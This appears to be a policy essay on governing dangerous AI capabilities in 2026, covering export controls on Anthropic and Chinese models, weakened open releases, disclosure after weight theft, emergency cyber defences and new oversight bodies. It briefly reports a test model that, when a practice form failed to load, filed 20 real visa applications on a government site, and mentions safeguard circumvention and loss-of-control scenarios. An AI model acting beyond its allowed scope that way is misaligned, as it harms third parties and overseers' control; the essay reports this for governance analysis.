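The US government has mostly favoured openness. In 2024 a Commerce Department report found no immediate need to restrict open models (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026, Washington was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). A ban would mainly constrain law-abiding users. It might have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, but criminals abroad could still have downloaded it.

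The government's most drastic step was against a closed model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and a limited group of users. Anthropic switched both off for all customers because it had no other way to be sure of complying at such short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular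 frontier model.

The order gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the method used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them too. Supporters of open weights often make this kind of marginal-risk argument. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

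The government partly cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had appropriate safeguards for sharing Mythos 5 with trusted partners. Outsiders can't judge whether the order prevented any harm, because the government didn't publish its evidence. But the order shows that a government can take a closed model away from everyone, including defenders, within hours, which it could not have done with published weights.

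### China's draft controls and weakened models

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban some of these exports outright. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the banned exports would include AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

Other models would need an export licence. According to ChinaTalk, a model would qualify if it met any of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The second test is a poor guide to danger. It would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but not Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which did better in Anthropic's test on open-source software. No Z.ai model had more than two trillion weights.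 GLM-5.3 might still qualify under the third test, which is vaguer.

The draft is also more lenient towards open weights than the word "ban" suggests. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development and exempts technology that is already public, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft's effect on open weights therefore depends heavily on whether officials would treat a general model that is very good at hacking as a banned attack tool or as ordinary open-source software. The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which a safety measure should discourage.

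Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The public could comment on the rest until 15 November. On 17 November, Ding and Anderson still described the ban as a proposal.

Some companies had already changed how they release models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before publishing it in November, that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The timing suggests that the draft influenced them, but Alibaba could also have commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

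A weakened model keeps most of the benefits of openness, and beginners can't easily restore the missing ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed at the first stage of Hacktron's PHP test, which is consistent with a real reduction in hacking ability, although a single test can't show why it failed. It is unclear how long such a reduction would last. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution. The companies still want their models to be good at programming, so someone with enough hardware could try to train the hacking skill back in, much as Z.ai improved GLM-5.2, and publish the result.

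## What can be done once a capability is loose

Export rules and weakened releases don't affect a model people have already downloaded. Published or stolen weights cannot be "unreleased", as Wasil, Smith and colleagues put it in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), but people can still make attacks harder to attempt, stop more of them and recover from those that succeed. There are more options after a sudden capability gain, because the developer still controls the model.

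### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* traces harm through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Rules about training and release act on the first two stages. The paper calls everything that works later *adaptation*, and divides it into three kinds:

- *avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive;
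- *defence* stops an attempt from causing the initial harm;
- *remedy* limits the damage after an attempt succeeds.

Suppose a gang wants to use a published model to lock a hospital's files. Police can help avoid the attack by arresting gang members, and a cloud company can help by refusing to rent the gang hardware. The hospital can defend against the attack by installing the latest security updates. If the gang gets in anyway, the hospital can remedy the harm by having staff work on paper while technicians restore the files from backups.

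The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. In an invented example, avoidance prevents 20% of attacks on a hospital, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. The remaining damage is 8% of what it would have been without these measures (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5). If a new model makes attackers so much better that defence stops only 40%, the damage triples to 24%. To get back to 8% by improving remedy alone, the hospital would have to prevent about 83% of the damage from each successful attack instead of half.

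Deterring misuse through punishment depends on catching people. In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI, including the prosecution of foreign states and criminal groups that misuse it. Its effect remains to be seen, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecution may deter an amateur at home, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence officer. Remedies such as good backups help regardless of who the attacker was, which flaw they used or how they got the model.

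### After a sudden gain

A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in its model can restrict access to a few users, warn the people whose software is at risk, and pause further training. Wasil and colleagues describe an emergency in which AI speeds up AI research until its developer loses control. They propose that the government halt development, secure the weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours. These steps also suit a large gain in hacking ability, though a full halt may then be unnecessary if the developer can control who uses the model.

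A pause is useful only while no rival has the same capability. It also costs the developer money and may deprive defenders of a tool, as happened when Anthropic switched off its newest models in June.

The encryption warning of December 2026 shows how news of a developer's discovery can reach the public without the details. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies backed the government's call to upgrade on the same day. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

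This approach gives owners instructions without revealing to attackers where to look. But owners have to take the warning on trust when they spend money, and they can't judge which of their systems to upgrade first. In an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, was surprised by the warning and called it "quite rare". Rarity helps because people take such warnings less seriously if agencies issue them often and nothing visible follows.

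Anthropic handled some of its own findings more openly. Shortly before the government's warning, it published four theoretical papers on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods for protecting data even from quantum computers. It had used unreleased Claude models in the research and showed drafts to outside cryptographers before publishing. According to the company's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), one paper describes a faster attack, in theory, on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack needs a quantum computer and beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still rates the two standards among the strongest available, but it has less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they rely on.

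Outsiders can't tell whether these papers were among the discoveries behind the government's warning. But the papers do show that owners who upgrade in a hurry may commit to an encryption method that later research weakens. They can reduce this risk by building systems that let them change encryption methods without replacing the equipment.

### After a release

A website that hosts weights can delete them, and a cloud company can refuse to run them, but both measures mostly affect casual users. After somebody leaked LLaMA's weights in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried copies, but people kept sharing the file. GitHub also removed the attack software ARTEX, but the number of ARTEX control panels grew afterward.

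In a made-up example, 950 casual users would each do one unit of damage by misusing a model, and 50 determined attackers would each do 100. Takedowns stop 90% of the casual users and 10% of the determined attackers. The number of people misusing the model falls by 86%, from 1,000 to 140, but total damage falls by only 23%. Takedowns can still be worthwhile because they are cheap and quick, but officials who count downloads will overestimate how much damage they have prevented.

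Refusing to rent hardware could do more against the largest models, because few people can run them at home. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and close accounts after complaints. But they usually can't tell which model a customer is running without inspecting private work, and some attackers use accounts hijacked from honest customers. A broad refusal would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which needed GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

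Governments can also stop using a model. The Center for AI Safety reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has banned DeepSeek's models from most government systems. This may protect the government's own data, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the models.

Unlike a theft, a public release lets defenders download the model too. They can test it on their own systems within days and find out which attacks it makes easy before most attackers have set it up. But the Japanese institute's results on GLM-5.3 came two months after the release, partly because its first test was faulty. Governments could shorten such delays by paying for test set-ups in advance, so that testers only have to add the new model.

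### After a theft

A developer that suspects a theft must first cut off the intruder and find out which model was copied, whether the thief got the whole file, and whether the copy was encrypted. Finding out can take months. In August 2022 LastPass said that an intruder had taken some of its source code but that it saw no sign of access to customers' data. That December it announced that the attacker had since copied backups of customers' password vaults.

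In March 2026, someone stole a key that METR, which tests AI models for their developers, used to access a developer's service. The thief used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR was slow to notice because it normally used the service heavily and had set no spending limit on the key. A stolen key is much less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it, but the case shows that unusual activity is hard to spot at an organisation that always uses a lot of computing.

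The developer then has to decide whom to tell. Investigators may want to keep a theft secret while they watch the thief, who could otherwise destroy evidence or hurry to use the weights. An announcement might also encourage others to buy or steal a copy from the thief. And the developer has selfish reasons to stay silent, since customers and investors may leave if they find out.

The argument for disclosing a theft early is that defenders otherwise prepare for the wrong date. Suppose a thief steals a model on day 0 and breaks into one organisation a day until defences are ready. If the developer notices on day 10 but says nothing, defenders finish on day 300, and the thief has 300 victims. If a public warning gets defenders to finish on day 150 instead, the number of victims falls to 150.

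A warning could also make the thief work faster. At two victims a day after the warning, the total would be 290 victims (10 + 2 × 140), and at three a day it would be 430. In this example, the warning cuts the defenders' remaining time from 290 days to 140, so it reduces the number of victims as long as the thief speeds up by less than about 2.1 times (290/140). A spy who had been using the model sparingly might speed up more than that, but a criminal who was already working at full capacity couldn't speed up much.

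In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-backed attacker had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures for detecting or blocking them. Five days later it reported that the intruders had got in through a tampered SolarWinds software update, which about 18,000 organisations had installed. This disclosure let others look for the same intruders in their own networks.

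A developer whose AI model has been stolen still has its own copy. It can use that copy to search the most important software for flaws, as the thief might, and send the results to the people who maintain that software. The two searches won't find exactly the same flaws, because chance plays a large part in each run. This is still probably the most useful thing the developer can do, and only the developer can start on the first day. It could not publish a complete set of countermeasures, because the model can keep producing new attacks.

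Telling a limited group is a compromise that sometimes works. In 2008, software makers secretly prepared a fix for a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. They released it together on 8 July, and the details of the flaw did not leak until 13 days later. But the embargo on the PHP fix in 2026 failed within a day. More people have reason to know about a model theft than about a single flaw, because a stolen model can be used to attack almost any software, while a flaw affects only certain products.

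The best policy is probably to tell the government and the maintainers of the most important software at once, and the public within days. The public announcement should say what the model can do and what owners should fix first. It can leave out how the thief got in until the developer has closed that route and checked that other developers don't have the same weakness. Investigators who want a longer delay should have to name an end date, because a secret investigation otherwise has no natural stopping point.

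### Emergency measures and their costs

Owners of computers can take the same emergency measures in all three cases. The quickest is to install missing fixes, starting with the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. CISA estimated in 2021 that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities. At 4%, an organisation with 1,000 unfixed flaws that can fix 50 a week could fix the 40 dangerous ones in the first week, if it knew which they were. If exploits became easier to produce and the dangerous share rose to 40%, the same team would need eight weeks even with a perfect list. Its list would also be less reliable, since existing ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human.

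Hurried fixes can cause failures of their own. *AI #195*, a post by the blogger Zvi, describes a rise in failures during one week in November 2026. Organisations insisted that most of these were not attacks, and blamed some on overloaded systems and others on rushed patching. Zvi plainly doubts some of these assurances. If they are true, part of the damage from the new models came from the effort to defend against them.

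When no fix exists, an owner can disconnect the machine, which protects it even from flaws that nobody has reported, but the service it provides is lost. In May 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplied nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and many filling stations ran out of fuel. A website that publishes opening hours can easily go offline for a few days, but a hospital or a fuel supplier needs another way to keep working.

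Keeping a service running after a cyberattack usually means people doing by hand what computers normally do. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches themselves. Manual work requires trained people and equipment that still has manual switches, both of which cost money even when nothing goes wrong. It is also slow, so a service can sustain it only for its most essential tasks.

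Backups make recovery possible, but only if attackers can't reach them. NotPetya destroyed all but one copy of the records that Maersk needed to rebuild its network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the local server offline before the attack. In 2021, criminals who had locked the files of Ireland's health service gave it the key free within a week, but it still took about four months to restore nearly all its servers. Organisations therefore need to practise restoring from their backups regularly, as well as store them, and should expect restoration to take weeks or months.

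Organisations can help each other by sharing the addresses, files and methods that attackers use. This costs little money, but it reveals that the organisation was attacked, and sharing with more recipients makes leaks more likely. Fast automatic sharing works best for attacks that repeat. If a model writes a new exploit for each victim, information about earlier exploits is less useful, although the attackers may still reuse servers or accounts.

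Small organizations need people to help them as well as information. In August 2019 criminals locked the computers of more than 20 local governments in Texas at once. The state sent response teams under a plan it had already made, and within a week all the affected governments had moved on to repairs. Such teams can be overwhelmed, as the firms that turned away hacking victims in October 2026 were. A team that can help 20 organizations a week would need 20 weeks to help 400, so a state has to decide in advance whether to help water utilities before schools.

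All these measures cost money even if no attack follows. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, and leave society exposed if they wait for firm evidence. One answer to this dilemma is to agree on triggers before an emergency, while there is time to debate them. For instance, a health service could decide now to disconnect any system whose flaw a public model can exploit, if staff can't install a fix within two days.

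### Who is in charge

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect an AI emergency, pass the warning to the right officials and respond. They found gaps at each step. Developers had no duty to report a dangerous ability if they noticed it outside a formal safety test. A warning might reach a junior official who didn't know whom to call, or a senior official who didn't see why it mattered.

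Proposals include a dedicated office for AI emergencies, a staffed hotline, government auditors inside AI companies, and regular drills. Written plans would name the triggers, the first steps and the people to contact, including those at companies that rent out computing power. Most of these ideas come from other fields, such as nuclear safety and pandemic planning. They are sensible, but nobody has tested them in an AI emergency.

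The paper covers three scenarios: a stolen model, a published model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and loss of control. It lists government responses only for loss of control. For the other two, it lists ways to prevent the event, on the grounds that little can be done later. That is true of the model weights themselves, but it leaves out hospitals, utilities and software maintainers, which can still do a great deal.

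Legal duties to report a theft are patchy. The EU's voluntary code asks signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer could therefore comply with that part of the law while keeping a theft secret during the months when a warning would be most useful.

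In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Its remit includes reviewing how developers report breaches. Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force* reports that the task force's mandate identifies biosecurity and water supplies as especially vulnerable and makes AI developers ultimately responsible for the risks from their models.

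The task force soon told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) connects this demand to a case at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. Anthropic reported this itself, and the department processed none of the applications.

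*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from Trump's AI task force that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." At its first meeting, the task force agreed to design a system for early warnings about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but it did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents, including those that occur during training, but these are also voluntary.

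AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors may make it harder for a company to hide a theft, but they would not help a water utility defend itself against an attack that uses the stolen model, and they have no access to foreign companies that publish weights.

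A theft or release in one country can endanger every other, so governments also need to warn each other. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable if a criminal group steals a model or an AI agent gets out of control, since both governments would want to stop the damage. It would be much less useful if one government suspected the other of a theft.

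In 2024 CISA held two exercises with AI companies on security incidents that involve AI, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. Neither is a plan for protecting the public after a capable model's weights are stolen or published. It is unclear whether any government has such a plan. Agencies may keep one secret, but a secret plan would be of limited use because it would depend on hospitals, utilities and volunteer programmers who had never seen it.

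The table sets out what such a plan could contain.

| | First three days | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden gain** | The developer restricts the model, secures the weights and warns the government and the maintainers most at risk | Vetted defenders test their own systems; maintainers fix the worst flaws; the developer decides whether to end any pause | More defenders get access; owners replace what they can't fix before rivals catch up |
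| **Publication of weights** | Testers and defenders download the model and try it on important software; hosts remove copies altered for misuse | Testers publish what the model can do; cloud companies act against known abusers | Testers check whether further training has made the model more dangerous |
| **Theft of weights** | The developer cuts off the intruder, saves the evidence and tells the government and key maintainers; a public warning follows within days | The developer establishes what the thief took and uses its own copy to find flaws for maintainers to fix | Police and intelligence agencies look for copies; other developers close the same route |
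| **All three** | Owners install the most urgent fixes, disconnect exposed systems that have none and check that their backups are out of reach | Essential services work by hand where necessary; response teams help small bodies; owners restore damaged systems | Governments compensate victims where schemes exist and hold drills; owners retire equipment that no longer gets fixes |
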